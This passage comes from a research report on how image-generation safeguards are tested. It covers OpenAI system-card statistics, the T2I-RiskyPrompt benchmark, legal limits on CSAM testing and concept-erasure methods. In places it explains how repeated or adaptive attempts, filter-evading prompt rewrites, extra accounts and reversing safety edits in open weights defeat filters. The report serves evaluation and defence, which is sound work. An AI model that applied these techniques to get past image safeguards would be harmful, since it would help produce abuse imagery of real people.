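All the 2026 figures depend on the judge model's classification of what breaks the policy. In the April test, OpenAI ran it with a high level of reasoning and took the consensus of ten judgements per image. Repetition reduces random errors but does little about systematic ones, because a model that misreads a sexual innuendo or doesn't recognise an extremist symbol will usually make the same mistake all ten times. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the model's judgements matched those of human reviewers.

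Small errors by the judge matter because so few violating images get through. The judge labelled 2,427 of the standard-mode images safe. If 1% of these actually broke the policy, and the filters had also let them through, the number of violating images reaching users would rise from 27 to 51. If the judge instead wrongly labelled ten harmless images as violations, and both filters had passed them, those ten would make up more than a third of the 27 apparent failures. The filters would then look worse than they are, and their failures would seem to overlap more than they do.

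The least visible errors are those the judge shares with the filters. OpenAI builds both the judge and the filters to apply its own policies, and if both miss some kind of abuse, the resulting pictures appear in the table as safe outputs. Finding these errors requires human reviewers, preferably ones who did not help build the system, to check a sample of the pictures the judge passed.

### September 2026: differences too small to measure

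Images 2.5 came as two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI ran both, along with Images 2.0, on the same adversarial prompts. This is a better design than comparing new results with old ones, because the prompts and the judging are the same for every model. OpenAI reported these overall results:

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
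| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Sunburst's unsafe-shown rate is a third lower than Images 2.0's, but OpenAI states that none of the differences in this column is statistically significant, either overall or in any category. It counts a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

OpenAI compared the two models using McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results such as two models' responses to the same prompts. The test ignores prompts that both models passed or both failed, and checks whether the rest favour one model by more than chance would explain. OpenAI published percentages without counts, but the overall rates fit 51 failures for Images 2.0 and 34 for Sunburst if the set had 3,112 prompts, as it did in April. If Sunburst had failed only on prompts that Images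 2.0 also failed, the improvement would have been 17 prompts to none, which is easily significant. The actual improvement was not significant, so most of Sunburst's failures must have come on prompts that Images 2.0 had handled safely. Luck may therefore play a large part in any single attempt, which would help a user who keeps trying.

Sunburst may well be safer, but the test was too small to confirm it. To have a four-in-five chance of confirming a fall from 1.64% to 1.09%, OpenAI would have needed roughly 7,000 prompts per model. The test did show that both new models drew safe images in response to hostile prompts more often than Images 2.0 did, but there is no clear sign that the filters got better at catching unsafe images.

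The results by category rest on much smaller numbers. The counts in this table are worked out from OpenAI's percentages, and the last column gives the highest true failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with Sunburst's result:

| Category | Prompts (approx.) | Images 2.0 failures | Sunburst failures | Sunburst's true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 4 | 1 | 2.4% |
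| Extremism | 39 | 1 | 0 | 7.4% |
| Political | 282 | 3 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Abuse | 118 | 3 | 2 | 5.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 245 | 6 | 7 | 5.3% |

Sunburst failed on one sexual prompt and the older model on four, but the difference could be due to chance. Even in the most favourable case, in which Sunburst's one failure was also among the older model's four, the models differ on only three prompts. If both models were equally likely to fail, all three differences would favour the same model one time in four, just as three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four.

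The zero for extremism is the easiest figure to misread. If the true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 39 attempts is (1 − p)³⁹. This stays above 5% until p reaches 7.4%, so a filter that failed on one extremism prompt in fourteen could still have produced the perfect score. As an approximation, zero failures in n attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n. The March 2025 card uses an even smaller sample for instructions for illicit activities, reporting a success rate of 0.999 at blocking them on a red-team set of 25 examples. Even a perfect score on 25 prompts would be compatible with a true failure rate of 11%.

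Images 2.5 depends almost entirely on blocking to handle sexual requests safely. Sunburst gave a safe image for only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, and the safeguards blocked another 89.1%. For hate prompts, the model gave a safe image 87.7% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 11.9%. A weakness in the filters would therefore matter far more for sexual requests than for the other categories.

Neither 2026 card gives a separate result for NCII or for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so neither shows how well ChatGPT blocks requests to undress a photograph of a classmate. The "Sexual" category can cover anything from an invented nude to a sexual fake of a real person. In the September results, "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" fall under "Other", together with religious satire, jailbreak attempts (prompts worded to get around the safeguards) and requests based on uploaded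 images. OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but it doesn't publish the results in these cards.

### Why scores from different cards can't be compared

Images 2.0 scored 0.87% in its own card in April and 1.64% in the September card for Images 2.5, where OpenAI used it as the baseline. If the two tests were equivalent and of equal size, chance would very rarely produce such a gap. Something must have changed, whether the prompts, the judge, the filters or the way OpenAI counted. The September card doesn't identify the cause. A slightly stricter judge would be enough to explain the gap, since reclassifying as unsafe 1% of the images passed as safe in April would raise the rate to 1.64%.

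In a side-by-side test on the same prompts, Flare did slightly better than Images 2.0, though not significantly. Flare's 1.41%, compared with the 0.87% in the older card, is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards had become worse. Nor does the 2.9% from March 2025 show that the system had become almost three times as safe by September 2026. OpenAI limits its findings to one fixed set of prompts and the particular models and safeguards it tested.

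Neither 2026 card gives a rate for over-refusal, which is the bigger gap in the record. The prompts in both tests were meant to produce violating images, so the tests couldn't show how the system treats innocent requests. Most of the images were still harmless, however, and OpenAI could have reported how many of those its filters would have blocked. On the precision of its biological-risk monitor, OpenAI says only that it is comparable to that of its text filters. In the March 2025 results, a modest gain in safety came with a large rise in wrongful refusals, so an unsafe-shown rate published alone can't show whether a system has become more accurate or just more restrictive.

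Readers also can't use these rates to calculate how many harmful images people generate in actual use, because OpenAI doesn't publish how often people send prompts like the ones in its tests. At 4 billion images a week, if one request in 10,000 were of this kind and 1.09% of those succeeded, users would receive about 4,400 violating images a week. If one request in a million were of this kind, they would receive about 44.

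### What other developers publish

Google reports the quality of its image models in more detail than their safety. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the company had people choose between pairs of images and converted their choices into ratings with margins of error. The model scored 1,073 ± 5 for overall preference, against 1,047 ± 5 for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5. The safety section lists kinds of evaluation, including red teaming by specialists and assessments by staff outside the development team, but gives no results for any of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) follows the same pattern.

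The Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card refers readers to the card for the model it is based on, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, for further safety details. The table in that card reports safety results, including a measure of unjustified refusals, as changes from an earlier model, such as −3.1% for breaches of policy in text. Without the earlier model's rate, a reader can't tell how common the breaches are. The content-safety tests also scored written answers, so they don't show how often the image model produces forbidden images.

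Without an over-refusal rate, customers' anecdotes can offer some evidence. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained that the safety filter on Gemini 3 Pro Image (nicknamed Nano Banana Pro) kept blocking ordinary product pictures. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests which customers an over-refusal test should include. *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google launched a newer model, Nano Banana 3, in December 2026.

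xAI, the company behind Grok, has published a figure that invites misunderstanding. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on several thousand harmful requests in six languages, and at most 0.02 when users add jailbreaks. But Grok 4.20 itself produces only text. When someone asks for a picture, it calls a separate tool, Grok Imagine, and the card contains no test of that tool's images. xAI published the card in April 2026, after Fontana and colleagues had collected more than 1,500 public conversations in which Grok produced sexual fakes. That August, the company announced a new image model in xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026), a post that reports second place in public rankings for both generation and editing and doesn't mention safeguards or safety tests at all.

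Microsoft AI assumes in its *MAI-Image-2.6 Model Card* that image models can produce harmful content despite technical safeguards, and describes filters on both prompts and outputs. For a faster variant of an earlier model, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2e Model Card* refers readers to the original model's card for the safety evaluation. This is adequate only if the variant behaves like the original, which a developer can easily check by running both on the same prompts, as OpenAI did with Sunburst and Flare.

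Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models and releases some of them with open weights, designed its tests most directly around the harms that matter here. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, outside evaluators tried to produce CSAM and NCII with text alone, with one uploaded picture and with several. The company trained the model further in response, then commissioned a final test before deciding whether to release it. That test used about 2,800 prompts and included other open-weight models for comparison. The company says its model showed "high resilience". If that meant no failures in 2,800 attempts, the true failure rate on such prompts would probably be below about 0.1%, a much tighter limit than any category in OpenAI's September card allows. However, that limit would apply only to unaltered copies of the model.

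Black Forest Labs (2026) said in a February post that it had its outside evaluator, Cinder, run the same attacks on rivals' models to assess the marginal risk of its own releases. OpenAI's September test compared Images 2.5 only with its predecessor, Images 2.0, so it can show whether the new model is safer than the old one but not whether it is easier to misuse than models available elsewhere.

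## How should outsiders test filters against determined users?

OpenAI publishes failure rates per attempt. In its April 2026 test of Images 2.0, 0.87% of standard-mode attempts ended with a violating image reaching the user. But someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate can try again after each refusal, so the risk to the classmate is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

### How the odds grow with each attempt

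Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.87% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9913¹⁰⁰, or about 42%, so the user succeeds at least once with a probability of about 58%. Lower failure rates help, but persistence still erodes them:

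| Attempts | p = 0.87% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 58% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 98.7% | 39% | 4.9% |

A filter could fail on only about 0.05% of attempts if someone who tries 100 times is to have no more than a 5% chance of success. Confirming a rate that low would take nearly 6,000 attempts without a failure, almost twice as many prompts as OpenAI used in April.

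The 58% is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. It is too high for someone who keeps sending the same request, if most requests never work. Suppose a tenth of the test prompts succeed 8.7% of the time and the rest never do, which still averages 0.87%. A user who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times then has only about a 10% chance of success, which is roughly the chance of picking a prompt that can work. OpenAI ran its prompts more than once in thinking mode, and a breakdown of those runs by prompt would show how much this matters.

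The 58% estimate is too low for someone who learns from refusals. If a user learned enough from each refusal to multiply their chance of success by 1.02, that chance would rise from 0.87% on the first attempt to about 6% on the hundredth, and the probability of at least one success would be about 94%. Users also learn from each other. Once somebody posts a wording that works, everyone who reads it can start there, so an average over a fixed set of prompts no longer describes their chances.

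In 2026 researchers at the security company Mindgard still obtained sexual and violent images from both ChatGPT and Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, because a request that works one time in 20 would still fail in all of ten independent attempts about 60% of the time. A few refusals are therefore weak evidence that a developer has fixed a problem.

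### A worked example: T2I-RiskyPrompt

Researchers outside the companies have built public sets of test prompts for text-to-image (T2I) models. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) describes one of the more careful sets. It draws six categories from the usage policies of four image generators and three large technology companies: pornography, violence, disturbing images, illegal activities, copyright infringement and politically sensitive content. It divides these into 14 subcategories, separating weapons and conflict from bloody images, for example.

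The researchers began with 12,251 prompts, some from earlier datasets and some newly written. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to tidy the wording, and they removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o then assigned each prompt to one or more subcategories, and people checked its choices. The researchers ran the prompts through two open models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded those whose images lacked the intended risky element. For the remaining 6,432 prompts, they recorded what made the images risky.

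Those notes make the scoring more precise. The judge model receives a description of the element to look for and decides whether it is in the picture. It is right 91.8% of the time. But an image that breaks the rules in some other way counts as safe. The benchmark also allows for a little persistence, because the tester makes two images per prompt and counts the prompt as a failure if either is risky. If the attempts were independent, a system that failed on 4.6% of single attempts would fail on about 9% of prompts.

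Zhang and colleagues tested several filters on an older open model, Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Filter | Prompts that still gave a risky image |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| List of forbidden words | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 24.7% |
| Image classifier aimed at sexual content | 66.2% |
| Broader image classifier | 51.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% |

(The published average for the text classifier is 17.0%, but its 14 subcategory scores average 24.7%.)

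The word list looks like the best single filter by a wide margin, but the researchers wrote it for this benchmark because existing lists missed many of the benchmark's subjects. It wouldn't have that advantage against strangers' requests. The benchmark also has no harmless prompts, so it can't measure how often a filter wrongly blocks them.

The researchers then rewrote the prompts using five published methods for getting past filters. One method produced risky images at a high rate in several categories despite the word list, though it did worst against the text classifier. Other methods beat the text classifier, and all five did well against the image classifiers. Combining the filters helped, but some rewritten prompts still got through. The scores on plain prompts were therefore a poor guide to how the filters would hold up against an attacker. A tester who used only one method could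 also have misjudged which filter was stronger.

The benchmark can't establish how safe a commercial product is. It has no category for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and it tests text prompts but not edits to uploaded photographs. The study covered only open models, to which the researchers added filters themselves. It found that more capable models carry more risk, but the way the prompts were selected may have contributed to this result. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest failure rate, 92.3%, and the researchers had used it to help select the prompts. HiDream, which they had not used for selection, still had a rate of 90.3%, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The prompts are also public, so a developer could train a filter on them and get an excellent score that is weak evidence of how the filter handles new requests.

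### What a sound outside test includes

People other than the developer should write the prompts, because they are less likely to share its blind spots. Staff at victims' helplines and content moderators know how abusers phrase their requests, and speakers of other languages can find gaps that an English test would miss. The testers should keep some prompts private so they can reuse them after the developer has seen the results.

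A test needs both a fixed part and an adaptive part. In the fixed part, testers might send 200 requests 20 times each and report how many of the 200 succeeded at least once after one, five and 20 attempts. This would show how quickly the chance of success rises with repeated attempts, without assuming that the attempts are independent. The margin of error should be based on the 200 requests, not the 4,000 results. In the adaptive part, skilled testers change their approach after each refusal, as a determined user would. They should agree on a limit in advance, such as two hours or 100 attempts per goal, and publish it, because almost any filter will fail eventually and readers need to know how much effort a success took.

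Each forbidden request should have a harmless counterpart that resembles it, so that the test also measures how often the filter refuses acceptable requests. For a request to undress someone in a photograph, the counterpart might be a swimwear shop's request to edit its own catalogue picture. For a request for gore, it might be a request for an illustration for a first-aid course.

Human reviewers should check the judge model without knowing its verdicts. It usually flags few enough images for them to review every one, but they also need to review a random sample of the images it passed. Even if a sample of 300 passed images contains no violations, as many as 1% of the rest could be violations, so a larger sample may be worth reviewing.

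Testers should report results separately for each harm and each way of accessing the model. An average across all categories can hide a serious weakness in photo editing if the filters safely handle thousands of prompts about weapons. Safeguards differ between access routes, so the test should cover the developer's app, each filter setting in the API and some products that other companies have built with the model.

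Testers can lawfully and closely simulate NCII requests by using photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. The filter can't detect their consent, so it receives the same input as it would from an abuser. Using strangers' photographs would harm the people in them and could be a crime.

Testers should test again after the developer makes repairs. A developer can easily block the exact prompts in a report, so the retest should add new prompts aimed at the same weaknesses. It should also repeat the harmless counterparts to see whether the repair causes the filter to block more of them. The report should give the model version and the test dates, because hosted products change often.

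### The legal obstacle to testing for CSAM

Testers can't rely on a subject's consent when testing for CSAM, as they can with images of adults. AI-generated CSAM is generally illegal in the United States, and a tester who succeeds in making it may have committed a crime. As of September 2025, no federal protection covered companies or researchers testing whether a model could produce it, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Testers can also produce illegal images by accident. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that more testing would probably turn up images that would "trigger police at your door".

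Testers therefore use proxies, which are lawful tests meant to predict the result of the unlawful one. Thorn, the child-safety organisation, suggests that a model that can draw children and nude adults can also combine the two. Early evidence suggests that removing one of these concepts from the training data may not be enough to prevent this. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about a model that could still draw a child wearing glasses after its makers had filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children. The result is preliminary and may not carry over fully to abuse images, but it is a reason to doubt a developer who infers safety from filtered data alone.

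Proxies are thus better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. They are most useful for open-weight models, because users can delete any filter. If such a model can draw both ingredients, its developer should assume that it can make CSAM. Proxies are much less informative for a hosted product, where the main question is whether the filters work.

Developers can study parts of that question without making an illegal image. They can send forbidden text to the prompt filter with the image model switched off and count how much it blocks. An organisation with legal authority to hold abuse images can run an output classifier on them and report its error rates. Thorn depends on such partners, and its engineers told Mithani that waiting for the partners' feedback slows the work. Even together, these two tests don't measure how well the filters stop a user who adapts, because that user looks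 for requests the prompt filter misses and may produce images unlike those in the classifier's test.

The United Kingdom has gone furthest towards allowing the direct test. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, lets ministers create a legal defence for people they authorise to test whether technology can make prohibited material. The defence covers offences involving indecent images of children and the creation of fake intimate images of adults. Ministers can attach conditions, withdraw an authorisation and charge fees. The section protects no one until ministers make regulations and then authorise testers. In the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), recorded by Parallel Parliament, the government said that Parliament would have to approve the regulations and promised strict safeguards for the testing.

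The independence of the British scheme will depend on who does the testing. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of testers. The Act's wording is broad enough to include a university team, though fees and security conditions could keep smaller groups out.

American proposals are less advanced. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued for a narrow "safe harbor" law that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. Mithani describes some alternatives. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, similar to its 2022 policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law. The president could also issue an executive order, but a later administration could revoke either the letter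 or the order. Private agreements with individual companies would be hard to extend to the whole industry.

Two bills in Congress address AI-generated abuse images, but neither would legally protect people who test what a finished model can make. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, announced in *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) from Senator John Cornyn's office, concerns developers who screen their training data for known abuse images. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE AI Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop benchmarks for preventing synthetic CSAM and NCII and run a voluntary testing programme for vendors. It would also let victims sue developers whose controls were too weak, and ban products designed and promoted for getting around those controls, with no exception for research tools. Developers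 would therefore face more pressure to prove that their safeguards work, but the most direct way to prove it would still be legally dangerous.

An offender could abuse a safe harbour by posing as a tester. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would keep most impostors out but would also let the developer choose who examines its product. The Arkansas General Assembly (2025) set a similar limit by defining adversarial testing as work done "in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer", and the state's exemption gives no protection against federal law. The British approach looks better for obtaining independent evidence, provided that ministers authorise some testers whom the developers would not have picked.

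### Access, and the risk of losing an account

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that outside testers must usually ask for images that the usage policy forbids, so a company can close their accounts or take legal action even when everything they make is legal. In an accompanying post of the same title, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues announced an open letter asking companies for legal protection against being sued for good-faith research and technical protection against losing access because of it.

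Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. Companies may have changed their terms since, so testers should ask for written permission that names the accounts and the kinds of request it covers. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to intervene, arguing that small corporate safety teams can't evaluate the full range of risks alone. Neither a company's promise nor a law protecting researchers from companies would make CSAM testing legal.

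Bans also complicate the results, because they are a safeguard too. If a company closes an account after ten attempts, a user with a 0.87% chance each time has an 8.4% chance of success before the ban. Opening ten accounts raises that to 58%. Researchers whose accounts are protected from bans can measure the filters properly, but they won't learn how much bans would have slowed them down. A thorough study would use protected accounts for most of the testing and, with the company's agreement, a few ordinary accounts to record how many attempts a user gets before a ban and how easily a banned user can return.

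Some testers work for the developer under contract. They may see more of the system than an outsider could, and their work can be excellent, but the developer usually decides what they examine. Readers of their reports should check who chose the prompts, whether the tested filters were the ones the public gets, and whether the testers could publish the failures they found without the developer's approval.

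## Can a model be trained not to produce harmful images?

A filter has to stop every harmful attempt separately. A missed attempt would matter less if the model itself couldn't make the forbidden picture. Developers have three main ways of working towards that. They can remove material from the training data, edit the finished model so that it no longer draws a particular thing, or train the system to answer a forbidden request with a harmless picture.

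### Removing material from the training data

OpenAI used this method for DALL·E 2, which it released in April 2022, and described it in unusual detail in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. The company first specified which sexual and violent images it wanted to exclude and collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples for each category. It trained classifiers on these and improved them by having people label the images the classifiers were most likely to get wrong. It then ran the classifiers over its training data, hundreds of millions of captioned images, and deleted what they flagged.

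OpenAI set the classifiers to miss as few harmful images as possible, even though this meant wrongly flagging many others, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

OpenAI tested the effect of filtering by training two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when asked for it, though OpenAI gives no figure. But its images for the prompt "a ceo" showed almost only men. The unfiltered copy's images also showed more men than women, but the imbalance was smaller.

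Part of the reason was that filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too. But if the two words had been equally common at the start, women's share would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%, which hardly explains why the chief executives in the generated images were nearly all men. The filters may have removed particular kinds of pictures of women, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance.

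OpenAI responded by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and used the odds as the weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as if it appeared four times in the training data. After reweighting, "woman" was only 1% rarer than in the original data and "man" was 1% more common. However, reweighting can only repeat pictures that passed the filter, so it can correct the proportion of women more easily than the range of settings in which they appear.

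OpenAI later added a fix outside the model that applied whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. In its internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

### Stable Diffusion with and without the filter

Stability AI trained the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight image generator, on web images that included pornography, then filtered adult content out of the data for the 2.x versions, which allows a rough comparison. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested versions 1.4 and 2.1 on the same prompts and used an automated checker to judge the images. From the older version to the newer one, the share judged unsafe fell from 72.6% to 48.8% on sexual prompts, but rose from 28% to 34% on violent prompts and from 33% to 36% on political prompts. The percentages are consistent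 with about 200 images per category, so chance could explain the two rises but not the fall.

The fall is an imprecise measure of filtering's effect, because the versions also differ in other ways. The 2.x models have a higher resolution and a different text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers the image generator can use. An encoder that had learned less about sexual terms could lower the unsafe rate even without image filtering. Stability AI also loosened its filter between versions 2.0 and 2.1, so a stricter filter might have achieved more.

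Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, looked at what people did with the models instead. They searched Civitai, a site where people share altered versions of image models, for versions tagged as sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" (NSFW):

| Base model | Adult images in training data | NSFW versions | NSFW versions per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | 37,075 | 49 |
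| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Probably included | 19,015 | 69 |

Most of the drop from 37,075 to 186 reflects the unpopularity of the 2.x models for every purpose, rather than filtering. The ratios imply only about 930 other versions of 2.x, against more than 75,000 of 1.x. The last column is better evidence of filtering's effect, and the filtered model's figure there is less than half its predecessor's.

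Filtering may also have contributed to version 2.0's unpopularity. Users complained that it was poor at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles, and one wrote that people had abandoned it for this reason. They could keep using 1.x instead. Kamachee and colleagues think that Stability AI gave in to the backlash and returned to adult training images for Stable Diffusion XL in 2023, though the company didn't publish the details. If only one developer filters, it can lose users to a rival or to its own older model.

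### Can a model combine what it learned separately?

A model may still be able to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) after known abuse images are removed from its training data, because models can combine things they learned separately. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with harmless features in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. They trained models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses, and the models could still draw that combination. To prevent the dangerous combination, a developer would have to remove either all images of children or all sexual material from the training data.

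In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing images of children from training data. The example that Redmiles, a co-author, gave Mithani comes from this study. The researchers tried more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best found 93.9% of them but also flagged 35% of the images without children. In a dataset of billions of images, even that detector would miss millions of pictures of children.

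The researchers then trained models from scratch on two datasets, one of 2.3 million images and one of 34.3 million, with and without the filter. They asked the models for a child wearing glasses, as a lawful stand-in for abuse images, and had people judge the results. With the filtered models, 12 or fewer prompts gave a 95% chance of at least one success, so more than one attempt in five worked.

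Filtering raised the average age that raters gave the children in the pictures from about 7½ to about 15. That might make a model less useful to some offenders, but a 15-year-old is still legally a child.

Further training removed most of the remaining protection. After 16 minutes of training on 1,000 pictures of children, one filtered model needed only one more prompt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no extra prompts. The average apparent age of the people in the models' images fell to about 11 and 10, respectively.

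A perfect filter wouldn't have solved this. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, so no prompt could make the model draw it. After further training on 200 pictures of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

The filter also affected pictures of adults and places. Both filtered models drew older women when asked for a "mother". The one trained on the larger dataset had more trouble drawing playgrounds and more often drew "woman" as a painting or in another artistic style. A more precise filter fixed some of these problems but caused others.

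The study used glasses as an imperfect substitute for nudity and tested filtering alone, whereas a hosted product would also check prompts and images. But its datasets were small by commercial standards. A larger dataset filtered equally well would leave more pictures of children for the model to learn from, so the protection could be weaker in practice.

Creţu and colleagues did not test the removal of sexual material, partly because it is harder to define than childhood. They cite earlier work in which Stable Diffusion 2.x still produced explicit images even though its training data had been filtered. Removing every picture of a person from the training data worked for a version of GLIDE, but that model could not draw people at all, and few customers would want it.

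### Editing a finished model

Concept removal, which researchers also call erasure or unlearning, alters a trained model without starting again. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the original as a reference, then chooses a concept to remove and a harmless one to put in its place, such as nude people and clothed people. In simplified form, the method described in *CoreUnlearn* (2026) adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

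‖edited(unwanted) − original(substitute)‖ + Σ ‖edited(kept) − original(kept)‖

Each term measures how far the edited model's responses are from the original model's. The first is small when the edited model responds to the unwanted concept as the original did to the substitute. The second is small when both models respond the same way to every concept on a list of those to keep.

No list can cover every concept a model should keep, and concepts overlap. Nudity, for example, has much in common with swimwear, medical illustration and classical sculpture. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that this overlap limits how fully developers can remove one concept from a model without damaging related ones.

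An edit that reduces one kind of harm may also do nothing about others. In tests by Jing and colleagues, a method called SafeGen cut the rate of unsafe images on sexual prompts from 72.6% to 2.5%, but barely changed the rate on political prompts, from 32.8% to 32.3%.

Recent methods seemed to prevent harmful images with almost no damage to ordinary ones. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual measures had hidden the damage. One measure, FID, compares the general look of many generated images with that of real ones, and a lower score is better. Another, CLIPScore, measures how well a picture matches its prompt overall. Neither directly checks details such as whether a prompt for three dogs produces three dogs.

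Yousaf and colleagues therefore retested the methods with TIFA, which uses specific questions to check the objects, colours, numbers and relationships in each picture. For DES, one of the best recent methods, FID had improved from 17.23 to 16.23 and CLIPScore had fallen only from 26.5 to 25.5. But the TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, and accuracy on prompts about food fell by 13%. Another method, Adv-Unlearn, scored only 63.1 on TIFA.

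The researchers traced the loss to the text encoder, which these methods alter. The encoder gives each prompt a position in a mathematical space, with similar prompts close together. Safety training moves unsafe prompts towards safe ones, but it also squeezes harmless prompts together and changes which ones are neighbours. "Three golden retrievers" may then be harder to tell from "two golden retrievers". The spread of harmless prompts (their average squared distance from the centre) shrank to 80% of the original under DES and 72% under Adv-Unlearn.

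That is only a correlation, but the researchers also tried to reverse the damage. They added two terms to DES's training, one to penalise any loss of spread and one to preserve similarities between neighbouring prompts. The TIFA score recovered to 75.4, and attempts to get unsafe images succeeded 1.2% of the time, against 67.6% for the original model. So at least some of the loss in earlier methods was avoidable. A developer that reports only FID and CLIPScore has not shown that it avoided this loss.

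### Steering a request towards a harmless picture

Safety training can also teach a system what to draw instead. The distinction from concept removal is loose, since several of the methods that Yousaf and colleagues tested also redirect whole prompts. Jing and colleagues' own method, PromptSafe, shows the steps clearly:

1. A language model rewrites forbidden prompts as similar but safe ones. After checks, 572 pairs remain.
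2. Training produces a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that the system adds in front of the user's words. With it in place, the model should respond to a forbidden prompt much as it would to the safe rewrite.
3. A small separate network estimates how harmful each new prompt is and turns the soft prompt's strength up or down, so that ordinary requests hardly change.

The share of unsafe images fell from 38.2% to 2.4%, averaged over sexual, violent, political and disturbing prompts, while CLIPScore dropped only from 26.56 to 26.30. Both results may be less good than they look. The researchers used the same type of image checker to select the training pairs and to score the final images, so any unsafe image it fails to flag would count as safe. CLIPScore is also one of the measures that failed to detect the damage in Yousaf and colleagues' tests.

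Among commercial systems, OpenAI's thinking mode produces fewer violating images because of similar training, but the company's later model, Sunburst, still relied on blocking for most sexual requests. Steering seems to work less well when the forbidden element is the whole point of the request.

Training a model not to produce harmful images can also hide mistakes. If an art teacher asks for a permitted life drawing and gets a clothed figure, the system has refused part of the request without blocking it. A test of over-refusal that counts only blocked requests would miss this.

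### What lasts once the weights are public

Users of Stable Diffusion 1.x could turn off its filter for explicit images by editing the code that ran the model, and they could remove a soft prompt just as easily. The safety methods that Yousaf and colleagues studied change the text encoder but not the part that makes the image, so anyone who has the original encoder can undo the safety training by putting that encoder back, without retraining the model.

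Changes to the image-making part are harder to undo. Even so, *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) found that removed concepts can return when someone trains the model further. It proposes a way of choosing which parts to edit that reduces this recovery. Kamachee and colleagues describe another method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 training steps in 16 minutes. The two set-ups differ, so the times can't be compared exactly, but a determined user may be able to overcome this kind of resistance in minutes.

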